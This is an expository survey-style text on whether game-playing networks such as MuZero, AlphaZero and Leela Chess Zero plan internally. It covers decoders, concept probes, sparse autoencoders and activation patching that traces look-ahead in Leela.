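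Comparing weak and strong probes can also help show whether details were discarded or recoded. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones, as expected if some of that structure was encoded non-linearly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines networks trained on a size, such as depth of nesting, instead of the content. A non-linear probe recovered no more of the content than a linear one and generally scored slightly lower. If stronger probes also recovered no more from a chess network's hidden states, the details would more likely be missing than recoded, though an even stronger probe might still find them.

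### What the abstraction account predicts

An abstract plan could explain almost any failure to decode a board, so the explanation needs to be tested with predictions that could turn out wrong. If MuZero plans abstractly, its imagined states should give good values and moves but poor decoded boards, with the largest errors in details that don't affect the result. If the boards instead decode accurately many moves ahead, a network can plan without losing that detail.

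In AlphaZero, probes for strategic concepts should succeed where the board decoder failed. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) notes that the network represents concepts such as attacks and material advantage linearly. But an attack can be a feature of the current position, so finding the concept does not show that the network is planning one. If it is, strengthening the kingside-attack concept in a hidden state should also make the network choose moves that prepare such an attack.

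A strict version of the account predicts that Leela will not represent the exact squares of future moves. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found already counts against this version. A weaker version allows exact squares for the next few moves and predicts that Leela will represent later moves in coarser terms. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* is relevant because it extends the work on Leela to longer lines and alternative moves.

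Sokoban should be an exception. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push to the wrong square can make a puzzle unsolvable. A network that plans in Sokoban would therefore benefit from representing exact squares, and probes should be able to find them. If probes recover the paths of the boxes but not complete future grids, the chess decoder may have failed because it had to reconstruct every square, even if the chess network's plan exactly specified the few squares that mattered.

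## MuZero, a system known to plan over hidden states

DeepMind's MuZero chooses its moves with a tree search over hidden states, so it certainly plans. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether the hidden states a network plans over can be decoded into board positions. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and played slightly better in Go.

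### Two imagined moves

MuZero consists of three networks that train together. The representation network E turns the current position into a hidden state. The dynamics network G takes a hidden state and a move and outputs the next hidden state. The prediction network F takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board:

h₀ = E(current and past positions)
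hₖ = G(hₖ₋₁, aₖ)
(**p**ₖ, vₖ) = F(hₖ)

Here aₖ is the k-th imagined move. In games that award points along the way, G also predicts the points. In chess, each hidden state is as large as the output of one layer of AlphaZero's network.

The puzzle in which White gives up a knight on g6 shows how the search uses these networks.

1. E turns the position into h₀, and F gives the first move probabilities and value. MuZero looks up which moves are legal here and discards the rest.
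2. A simulation tries the knight move. MuZero encodes the move as eight grids, one of which marks the square the knight leaves and another the square g6. G combines these with h₀ to produce h₁, and F computes **p**₁ and v₁. The search stores h₁ in the tree and adds v₁ to the record of the knight move.
3. A later simulation tries the knight move again, retrieves h₁ and selects the pawn's capture on g6. G produces h₂ from h₁ and the capture, and F computes **p**₂ and v₂. The search averages v₂ into the records of both moves.

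If the networks are accurate, **p**₂ favors the rook's move to h4, which is checkmate. Unlike AlphaZero, MuZero never computes the board after these moves. Beyond the root, it doesn't check whether a move is legal or whether the game has ended.

### What the training loss leaves out

To train the networks, MuZero takes a position from a game it has played, along with the next five moves of that game. It runs G on those moves and compares the predictions at each step with what happened. For board games the loss is

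l = Σₖ₌₀⁵ [(zₖ − vₖ)² − **π**ₖᵀ log **p**ₖ] + c‖θ‖²

where zₖ is the game's result for the player to move at step k, and **π**ₖ is the list of move probabilities that the tree search produced at that point in the game. This is AlphaZero's loss applied to six successive hidden states, five of them imagined.

No term in MuZero's training loss compares a hidden state with a board, or the imagined hidden state h₃ with the one E would produce from the real position three moves later. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, and point out that the hidden state doesn't have to allow reconstruction of the input or match the true state of the game, which greatly reduces what the network has to keep track of. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a mathematical study of MuZero-style learning in linear systems, calls this way of training implicit learning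 of the dynamics, because the model learns them only by predicting costs, values and actions at later steps.

The loss may still lead the hidden state to preserve much of the board indirectly. The search has no list of legal moves beyond the root, so F must learn to give illegal moves almost no probability. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it learns this quickly. For F to rule out a blocked bishop move four moves ahead, the hidden state must contain some information about the piece in the way. The hidden state can safely lose a detail only if that detail affects neither the result nor any move the search is likely to consider.

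### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give a precise account of which details a model can get wrong. The value of a policy π at a state s is the total reward to expect from following π from there, with later rewards possibly counting for less. In chess it is the expected result of the game. A model is value equivalent, in their "proper" sense, for a set of policies Π if

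ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π

where v_π is the value in the real environment and ṽ_π is the value according to the model. The condition doesn't mention what the next state looks like. An earlier definition compared single-step updates of arbitrary value estimates, and when applied to all policies and all estimates it admitted only a perfect model. Under the proper definition, many different models can qualify even if Π contains every policy.

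Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy according to the model is also best in the real environment. They also prove that if a feature never affects values, the model may treat it in any way without losing value equivalence. One of their models of a small grid world made diagonal moves that the real environment forbids, but it still gave the correct value for every policy.

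A simple chess endgame shows how two different boards could share one hidden state. White, to move, has a king on g6 and a rook on d1, and Black has a king on h8. Each side also has one pawn:

| | White pawn | Black pawn | Best move | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position | a4 | a5 | Rook to d8, checkmate | White wins |
| Second position | a5 | a6 | Rook to d8, checkmate | White wins |

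The pawns block each other in both positions, so even the legal moves are the same. MuZero could use a single hidden state for both and still predict the value and the move probabilities correctly. A decoder could not recover the pawns' locations from that hidden state, so it would draw them faintly or guess, as with the rook that could be on any of four squares.

Whether the two positions are interchangeable depends on the policies in Π. Suppose Π includes a policy that moves the rook to d5 and then to a5. The move to a5 captures Black's pawn in the first position but is illegal in the second, where White's own pawn is on a5. A model that must evaluate this policy may need to distinguish the positions.

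Grimm and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also reduces a bound on the error in value equivalence, but only for the policy MuZero currently follows. Their guarantee of optimal planning therefore does not extend to MuZero. MuZero could merge positions under this theory, but the theory doesn't imply that it will, so one has to examine trained networks to find out.

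### Boards decoded from imagined states

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero with an added decoder on 9x9 Go, on Gomoku (five in a row on a 15x15 board) and on three Atari games. The decoder D received each hidden state, and training penalised the difference between its picture and the real board or screen at that point:

L = L_MuZero + λ Σₖ₌₀⁵ difference(oₖ, D(hₖ))

Here oₖ is the real board or screen after k moves, and λ is the weight of the decoder loss. For the Atari games, training also included a consistency loss, which pulls each imagined hidden state towards the one the representation network produces from the real screen.

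Adding the decoder changed playing strength little:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1089 | 1000 |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1049 | 1000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The Go rating comes from 200 games against the version without a decoder, and a lead of 89 points corresponds to winning about 62% of them. This lead probably doesn't mean that the decoder helps, because when Guei and colleagues varied the weights of the added losses, the Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear trend.

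They then ran the dynamics network on the moves of real games and decoded the result after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were clear after a few steps but blurred by 20. Even so, when the network predicted the whole game from the start, the decoded boards followed nearly the same path as the real ones in a simplified plot. In the Atari games, the decoded images matched the real ones for about five steps, the length used in training, and small moving objects blurred or disappeared.

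The search depends on states well beyond those five steps. Guei and colleagues measured playing strength with searches of 400 simulations, and they report that these searches had an average tree depth of about 15 moves in Go and Gomoku.

Decoding part of a search tree in Gomoku gave accurate boards at nodes that followed legal moves. The decoded boards were blurry when the search had placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black had already done so, and the value still correctly indicated a win for Black. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. The blur is weak evidence of abstract planning, because no legal board exists at these nodes for the decoder to draw, but the results do show that the value can stay correct when the decoded board is blurry.

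### The effect of training the decoder jointly

The decoder loss updates the weights of the representation and dynamics networks as well as the decoder, so it trains these networks to preserve the board in their hidden states, much as the autoencoder loss did in the Game of Life. The clear decoded Go boards show that MuZero can plan with decodable hidden states, but not that a MuZero trained without the decoder loss has them.

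The quality of the decoded pictures also depended on how heavily training weighted the decoder loss. In Breakout, pictures decoded from the current screen, without any imagined steps, were mostly wrong when the weight was 15 or less and much better when it was 25 or more. Among the networks trained with the consistency loss, those with worse pictures played at least as well, scoring 384 and 382 at weights of 1 and 15, compared with about 359 at both 25 and 35.

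This is some of the most direct evidence that good play doesn't require decodable hidden states. But a lower weight also gives the decoder a weaker training signal, so the hidden states may have contained the missing objects and the decoder may have learned too little to recover them. Training a new decoder on each finished network, with the network's weights frozen, would separate these explanations.

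### An ordinary MuZero without a decoder

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues examined networks trained with the standard loss. One of their tasks was MountainCar, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. The car's state is fully described by two numbers, its position and velocity. MuZero's hidden state had four or eight numbers, so they could project it into three dimensions and plot it.

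The grid of positions and velocities was still largely visible in the plot, although MuZero was never trained to reproduce it. Parts of the grid were stretched or compressed, and states with similar values lay close together. States with nearly the same position and velocity lay far apart when the car needed many steps to get from one to the other. MuZero's hidden states therefore kept most of the information about position and velocity, but in a different arrangement. MountainCar is a poor test of whether MuZero discards irrelevant details, because position and velocity both matter to the car's success.

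De Vries and colleagues also compared two ways of following the same series of actions. They could give each real state to the representation network, or encode only the first state and let the dynamics network imagine the rest:

encoded: E(s₀), E(s₁), E(s₂), …
imagined: E(s₀), G(E(s₀), a₀), G(G(E(s₀), a₀), a₁), …

MuZero's sequences of encoded and imagined hidden states diverged repeatedly across experiments, and the imagined states appeared to occupy a completely different region. The two sequences should have nearly coincided if MuZero used a single format for both. The shared-format assumption fails in this system, which is known to plan, because no term in the loss ties the two kinds of hidden state together. A decoder trained only on encoded states would therefore receive inputs unlike any in its training, starting with the first imagined state.

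The mismatch did not stop MuZero from acting well. In a test that showed the agent the real state only once every ten steps, all the versions still solved MountainCar consistently, although this test used a single training run of each. De Vries and colleagues then added a loss that pulls the imagined states towards the encoded ones:

Σₖ ‖E(sₖ₊₁) − hₖ₊₁‖²

With this loss, the two sequences stayed closer together and MuZero learned MountainCar faster, but its final performance was the same. On CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the loss brought no clear benefit. These networks are tiny compared with one that plays chess, so the divergence may not be as large in chess, but the standard loss does nothing to prevent it there either.

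### Errors in what MuZero imagines

A decoded board can also be wrong because the dynamics network predicted the wrong future. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's predictions in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Breakout by comparing the total reward MuZero predicted for a series of actions with the total those actions earned. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with each added step, even for MuZero's own policy. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their training data.

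MuZero's learned model made larger errors on sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. These errors can affect planning because a search has to consider some moves that MuZero wouldn't normally play. Jinke He and colleagues ran a search that gave every action the same initial probability, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When MuZero's own action probabilities guided the search, it improved play in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but in Breakout it did no better than using those probabilities without search. They conclude that the probabilities keep the search in regions where the model is accurate. They also suggest that the model may help MuZero more by improving how it represents values and policies than by finding better plans.

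Their search replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model, which makes the model's errors more damaging than usual. They also didn't test board games, where the evidence for useful planning is stronger. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept improving with searches up to 100 times longer than those used in training, and performed as well as a search that used a perfect model of the rules.

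Guei and colleagues explain this tolerance of errors by the way MCTS averages values. If a move's true value is μ and the n values below it in the tree have errors δ₁ to δₙ, the search uses

average = μ + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ

Averaging the value estimates of several imagined states can cancel their errors. If the true value is 0.5 and four imagined states give 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, every estimate is wrong but their average is right. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averaging over 15 or 30 imagined steps made the errors much smaller than for single estimates. In Pong, averaging made no significant difference because the errors were mostly in the same direction. Such errors may still have little effect on which move the search chooses if they are about the same for every candidate, since the search only compares moves. The argument assumes that the errors stay bounded or cancel out, which Guei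 and colleagues observed in these games but did not prove in general.

In Guei and colleagues' experiments, more simulations improved MuZero's play in Go and Gomoku, but thousands of simulations made it worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman, where the errors were worse. MuZero therefore gained most from searching deeply in the games with the clearest decoded pictures. Decoding quality may give some indication of how accurate a model is, although Atari screens are also harder to reconstruct than Go boards.

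### A ball that the decoder could not draw

The best example of a decoder missing something important comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. Guei and colleagues' decoder could not draw the ball, even from the hidden state for the current screen. Yet the MuZero network that produced those hidden states averaged 359 points, while the human player in Schrittwieser and colleagues' results scored about 30. MuZero receives information about the screen only through the hidden state when it computes move probabilities and values, so the hidden state almost certainly contained information about the ball.

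The decoder probably misses the ball because it covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out loses very little accuracy. In Go, when the decoder weight was low, misplaced stones appeared around a *ko*, a situation in which the players could capture single stones back and forth forever if the rules did not forbid it. These errors also matter, because the exact stones there determine which moves are legal.

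The missing ball points to a limitation of the decoder, because errors caused by abstract planning should have fallen mainly on details that don't affect the result, such as the blocked pawns on the a-file. MuZero therefore supports the claim that a network can plan well over hidden states that decode poorly, but it gives much less support to the claim that abstract planning causes the poor decoding.

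## Strategic concepts found inside AlphaZero

If chess networks plan in terms of strategic concepts, probes for those concepts should succeed where the board decoder failed. McGrath and colleagues trained such probes on AlphaZero's network and predicted many human chess concepts from its hidden states, although the network was trained without human games. A later DeepMind project looked for concepts that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero's search selects from those it rejects. Both projects found strategic information in the network, but it is less clear that the network uses it to plan within a single forward pass.

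### Probes for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple example equals 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts come from Stockfish 8's evaluation, which scores features such as king safety, mobility, space and threats. The researchers also wrote 116 of their own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. A program can calculate all of these from the board, so nobody has to label positions by hand.

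Each probe is a weighted sum of the 16,384 numbers in one layer:

g(h) = **w**·h + b

For yes-or-no concepts, a further function maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ‖**w**‖₁, which pushes most of the weights to zero. The researchers trained each probe on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. They scored yes-or-no probes by accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives zero. They scored the other probes by r², the share of the concept's variation that the probe accounts for.

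The researchers trained probes on all 20 layers and on versions of the network saved over a million training steps. This gave them two controls, the input itself (layer 0) and a network with random weights (training step 0). Probes trained on random labels scored zero in every layer of every saved version.

For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they climbed through the early layers and typically levelled off around layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that later layers choose a move or compute features missing from their list. Some concepts behaved differently:

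| Concept | Where and when a linear probe could predict it |
|---|---|
| Whether the opponent threatens mate in one | Accuracy kept rising through all the layers |
| Stockfish's score for threats | Accuracy rose during training, then fell as AlphaZero became stronger |
| Stockfish's score for material | After 100,000 training steps, later layers predicted it less well |
| Stockfish's score for imbalance (particular combinations of pieces) | Early layers predicted it, but the last shared layer did not |

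AlphaZero may have learned a better measure of threats than Stockfish's formula, so the score could fall even if the network still represents the concept.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts. When they used only differences in piece counts, the piece weights settled after about 128,000 training steps near the values chess players normally use. When they used broader concepts, material and space mattered by step 2,000, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000, when the probes for them also improved. These results show that the value estimate varies with the concepts, but not that the network computes the value from them, since the regression used concept scores calculated from the board rather than from hidden states.

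These results fit the idea that AlphaZero represents chess partly in strategic terms. However, every concept on the list describes the current position, so the results do not show that the network plans in those terms.

The mate-threat probe comes closer to look-ahead because a threat depends on a move the opponent has not yet made. McGrath and colleagues found another possible sign of look-ahead in the errors of their probe for Stockfish's total score. Among the 0.05% of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 in total, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's in 12, and in all 12 Black was about to lose the queen in an exchange. Their explanation is that AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to predict the rest, whereas Stockfish searches further when pieces are being traded. The network may instead have learned that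 a queen under attack is bad for its owner, which requires only the current position.

### From search lines to a direction in the hidden state

The levelling-off at layer 10 led McGrath and colleagues to call for ways of finding concepts that nobody had defined beforehand. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, developed one that starts from the search. An earlier version of the work, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives more of the experiments. They define a plan as a deliberate sequence of actions that serves one or more concepts, and they assume that similar plans share concepts. The method has four steps:

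1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games on which two versions of its network, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. The positions are likely to involve something the network learned late in training.
2. Run MCTS on each position. This gives a preferred line, 5 or 10 moves long, and rejected lines that branch off from it. To exclude near-ties, the researchers required a value gap of at least 0.20, a gap in visits of at least 10%, or both.
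3. Run the network separately on every position in these lines and record its hidden states.
4. Find a direction **v** in the hidden state that scores each position on the preferred line at least as high as its counterpart on a rejected line.

The last step is a convex optimisation problem, a type that standard software can solve reliably:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v**·h⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·h⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and all branch points j

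Here h⁺ₜ is the hidden state for the position t moves along the preferred line, and h⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the corresponding state for the rejected line that branches off at step j. Minimising ‖**v**‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in **v**, keeps most of those entries at zero. An all-zero **v** would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version needs a margin between the two scores. For concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

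Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The preferred line gives (2, 1) and then (3, 0), while the rejected line gives (1, 2) and then (1, 3). The direction (1, 0) satisfies the conditions because it scores the preferred line higher at both steps, with 2 and 3 against 1 and 1. The direction (0, −1) also satisfies them, with −1 and 0 against −2 and −3. The lines alone therefore cannot show which direction the network uses.

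In AlphaZero, one pair of ten-move lines gives only ten conditions on the 16,384 weights of a direction, so some direction will almost always satisfy them, whatever the lines have in common. Evidence for a concept therefore has to come from positions that were not used to find it.

Schut and colleagues checked the optimisation by applying it to concepts people had already labelled and measuring how often the conditions held on new positions. An unrelated direction would satisfy about half of the conditions.

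| Labelled concepts | Last shared layer | First layer of the value head | First layer of the policy head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Parts of Stockfish's evaluation | 76% | 75% | 77% |
| Themes from strategic puzzles | 92% | 92% | 90% |
| Openings in general | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Probes detected the strategic themes well, which supports the prediction that probes for ideas succeed on AlphaZero. But this is weak evidence that the network uses the themes to choose moves. The middle column shows that the themes were just as easy to detect in the first layer of the value head, which has only 64 numbers. Those numbers feed into the value estimate but not the move probabilities, so they could not affect the network's choice of move in that pass.

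### Filtering by teachability and novelty

Schut and colleagues then tested whether each direction picked out something that another network could learn. They collected new positions, called prototypes, in which **v** again scored the preferred line above a rejected one. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero's network that chose the same move as the finished network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student on some prototypes to reduce

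Σₓ KL(πₜ(x), πₛ(x))

where πₜ and πₛ are the move probabilities of the finished network and the student, and KL is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. They then counted how often the student chose the finished network's move on the remaining prototypes.

In the examples shown, students learned more from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After fifty passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of ordinary self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions.

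To test for novelty, they compared hidden states from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with hidden states from the same number of human positions. They reconstructed each **v** from the main directions of each set separately, and kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave a smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. Passing this test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but not that no human knows it.

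### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the final test. They first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, which were not labelled by concept, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

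| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the scores in the table and the split between concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would then be at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly strong for a small sample.

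The cause of the grandmasters' gain is harder to establish because they had no control group, whereas the student networks were compared with a group trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's lines may have prompted the players to look for unusual moves in general, though they think players this experienced would be less susceptible. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

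In one of the puzzles, a strategic plan depends on the exact square of a single pawn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking a black pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better, but White would be lost if the pawn had not moved there. Schut and colleagues describe the concept more broadly, as exploiting weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces.

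### A plan or an evaluation

The preferred and rejected lines come from MCTS, and the network receives each position in them as a new input. The hidden state h⁺₃ is therefore what the network computes when given the board three moves later, not what it computes about that board while choosing the present move. A network with no look-ahead could produce hidden states that satisfy the conditions if it recognised good positions once the search had reached them.

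When the researchers compare only positions with the same player to move, a direction that simply measured a position's value would often satisfy the conditions too, because they selected many of the lines for their difference in value. It would fail when they include both players' turns, because the value then changes sign from one position to the next.

Prototypes helped students more than random positions did, which suggests that the surviving directions are more specific than "this position is good". They may still encode evaluations, since an evaluation can be specific too. For example, "Black's king has lost its pawn cover" is a reason to prefer one position to another, but the network might represent it only after the cover has gone. To be evidence of planning within a forward pass, the concept would have to be present in the hidden state for the starting position, before any of the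 moves in the line are played.

### Contrastive sparse autoencoders

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart extended this approach to Leela and included the starting position. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from the list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)
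ĥ = W₂f + b₂
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps few features active at once. Researchers don't have to name the features beforehand. They find the positions that activate each feature most strongly and try to work out what those positions have in common.

Poupart's version takes in the hidden state for the starting position joined to the hidden state for a later position, from either a preferred or a rejected line. It divides the features into common ones, c, and distinguishing ones, d, and adds another loss:

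‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected lines, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term pushes the common features to be the same for both lines. The second penalises any distinguishing feature that is active for both. If this works, c should describe the starting position and d should describe what makes one line better than the other.

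The distinguishing features separated the two kinds of line only weakly. When a linear probe used them to identify preferred lines, 57.5% of the states it picked out were correct, compared with 54.1% when it used the common features, which should have been useless for this. Guessing would give 50% if the two kinds of line were equally frequent. The accompanying discussion describes the common features as the better ones, which contradicts these figures. Poupart also picked out features that seemed to respond to the safety of pieces and to threats by rooks. These features are worth testing further, but they are not evidence of a plan, because both safety and threats can be properties of a single board and Poupart selected the examples by hand.

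The distinguishing features have the same limitation as the directions found by Schut and colleagues. Half of the autoencoder's input comes from a later board that the search has already reached, so a feature can separate the lines of play even if it is absent when the network first evaluates the starting position.

### The intervention that would test for planning

Schut and colleagues did intervene on AlphaZero, but with concepts that people had labelled. They took puzzles grouped by strategic theme, such as vacating a square for another piece, with 100 positions per theme. They then pushed the hidden state for each position towards the theme's direction:

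h̃ = (1 − α)h + αβ(‖h‖/‖**v**‖)**v**

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the change, and β sets the size of the added part relative to the hidden state. A β of 0.01 worked best. The change could increase the share of puzzles that the policy network solved without search, and directions that had scored higher on new positions helped more. This is evidence that the network uses strategic information when it chooses a move. However, it could do this by favouring moves that usually suit the theme, without working out what follows.

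A test for planning would use a direction discovered from search lines and change it in the hidden state for the starting position. Like the patching test for whether a network compares lines, it would need two nearly identical positions. In position A the plan works, while in position B one of its later moves fails. The experimenter would give B the same amount of the concept as A and leave the rest of the hidden state alone:

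h̃_B = h_B + [(**v**·h_A − **v**·h_B) / ‖**v**‖²] **v**

If **v** encodes that the plan works, the change should make the plan's first move more likely in B, and the opposite change should make it less likely in A. If **v** is only a general evaluation, the change should alter the value estimate but barely affect the move probabilities. Changes of the same size in random directions would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

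Even a clear result could come from a learned pattern that distinguishes A from B. The experimenter could reduce this doubt by training probes to detect the plan's later moves and applying them to layers after the one where **v** is changed. If changing **v** also changed which later moves the probes detected, and blocking the change in later moves removed the effect on the first move, the network would be using the concept together with specific future moves to make its choice.

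## Future moves found inside Leela Chess Zero

Schut and colleagues found concepts in hidden states for positions that AlphaZero's search had already reached, so their results do not show what the network represents while it chooses the first move. Jenner and colleagues gave Leela's policy network only the starting position of a puzzle, and from its hidden states they could predict where the solver's second move, two turns ahead, would land. When they damaged the information stored on that square, Leela became much less likely to find the first move.

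### Why Leela is easier to inspect

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It holds a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, as a language model does for each word or piece of a word. AlphaZero's convolutional network also has separate numbers for each square, but it moves information between squares differently.

In a transformer, components called attention heads carry information from square to square. For every pair of squares i and j, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ that sets how much square i receives from square j:

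Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of [(W_Q hᵢ)·(W_K hⱼ) + bᵢⱼ]

Here hᵢ is the list of numbers at square i, W_Q and W_K are learned matrices, and bᵢⱼ is an extra term that Leela computes from the whole board. The softmax makes the weights for each receiving square positive and add up to 1. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, so Leela's 360 heads have about 1.5 million in total. A researcher can stop a head from passing information from one square to another by setting a single weight to zero. No single number does this in a convolutional network, where each convolution passes information only between adjacent squares.

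Leela also scores each move using only the final numbers at the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square where it lands (the target). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would store future moves on their source or target squares too, so they looked there.

*Chessformer* (2026) reports a similar advantage in other chess networks that keep one list of numbers per square. The researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to extract features from one such network, MAIA-3. Many features responded to forks and pins and were most active on the squares involved.

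### Choosing puzzles that call for look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides, at least three moves long. They used a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights compared with Leela's 109 million, to remove puzzles that simple patterns might solve. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

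- The weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious and there was only one third move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. Filtering raised the share of sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

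The knight sacrifice described earlier is one of their examples. Black's king is on h8, behind a pawn on h7. When that pawn captures the knight on g6, it opens the h-file for White's rook, which moves from d4 to h4.

### Damaging the square where the rook will land

Activation patching needs a second board that differs slightly from the first. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly affected the probability the weak network gave it. They then chose the one that altered the weak network's move probabilities least. The patches should therefore affect computations that Leela performs and the weak network does not.

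In the knight puzzle, the change is on h6. A piece there would block the rook's check from h4 but would not stop the knight from reaching g6.

The researchers ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the 768 numbers at one square and one layer with those from the altered board. They measured the fall in the log odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In the knight puzzle, the most important square changed from layer to layer:

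1. In an early layer, patching h6 had the largest effect.
2. In a middle layer, h4 became important.
3. In a late layer, g6 dominated.

The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because h6 is the only square where the two inputs differ, and Leela uses the numbers at g6 to score the knight's move. But h4 is empty on both boards and is not involved in the knight's move, and it matters in this line because the rook will land there.

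Across the puzzles, patching the third move's target at layer 10 also cut the log odds, by an average of 1.88, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

The opponent's target square had no comparable effect of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse.

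### From h4 back to g6

If Leela uses the rook's future move to choose the knight's move, information has to get from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time, and L12H12, the 12th head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect.

The attention head L12H12 often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the knight puzzle, it carries information from h4, where the rook will land, to g6, where Leela scores the knight's move. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time". In 29.8% of puzzles, the attention weight connecting these two target squares was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights.

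They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the third move's target matters around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's target dominates after layer 12. In most puzzles, though, zeroing this weight had a smaller effect, so Leela must often pass this information by other routes or find the move without it.

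Leela would also have to compute the rook's effect on h4. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow how a piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In a rook head, a square exchanges information mainly with squares that a rook could reach from it.

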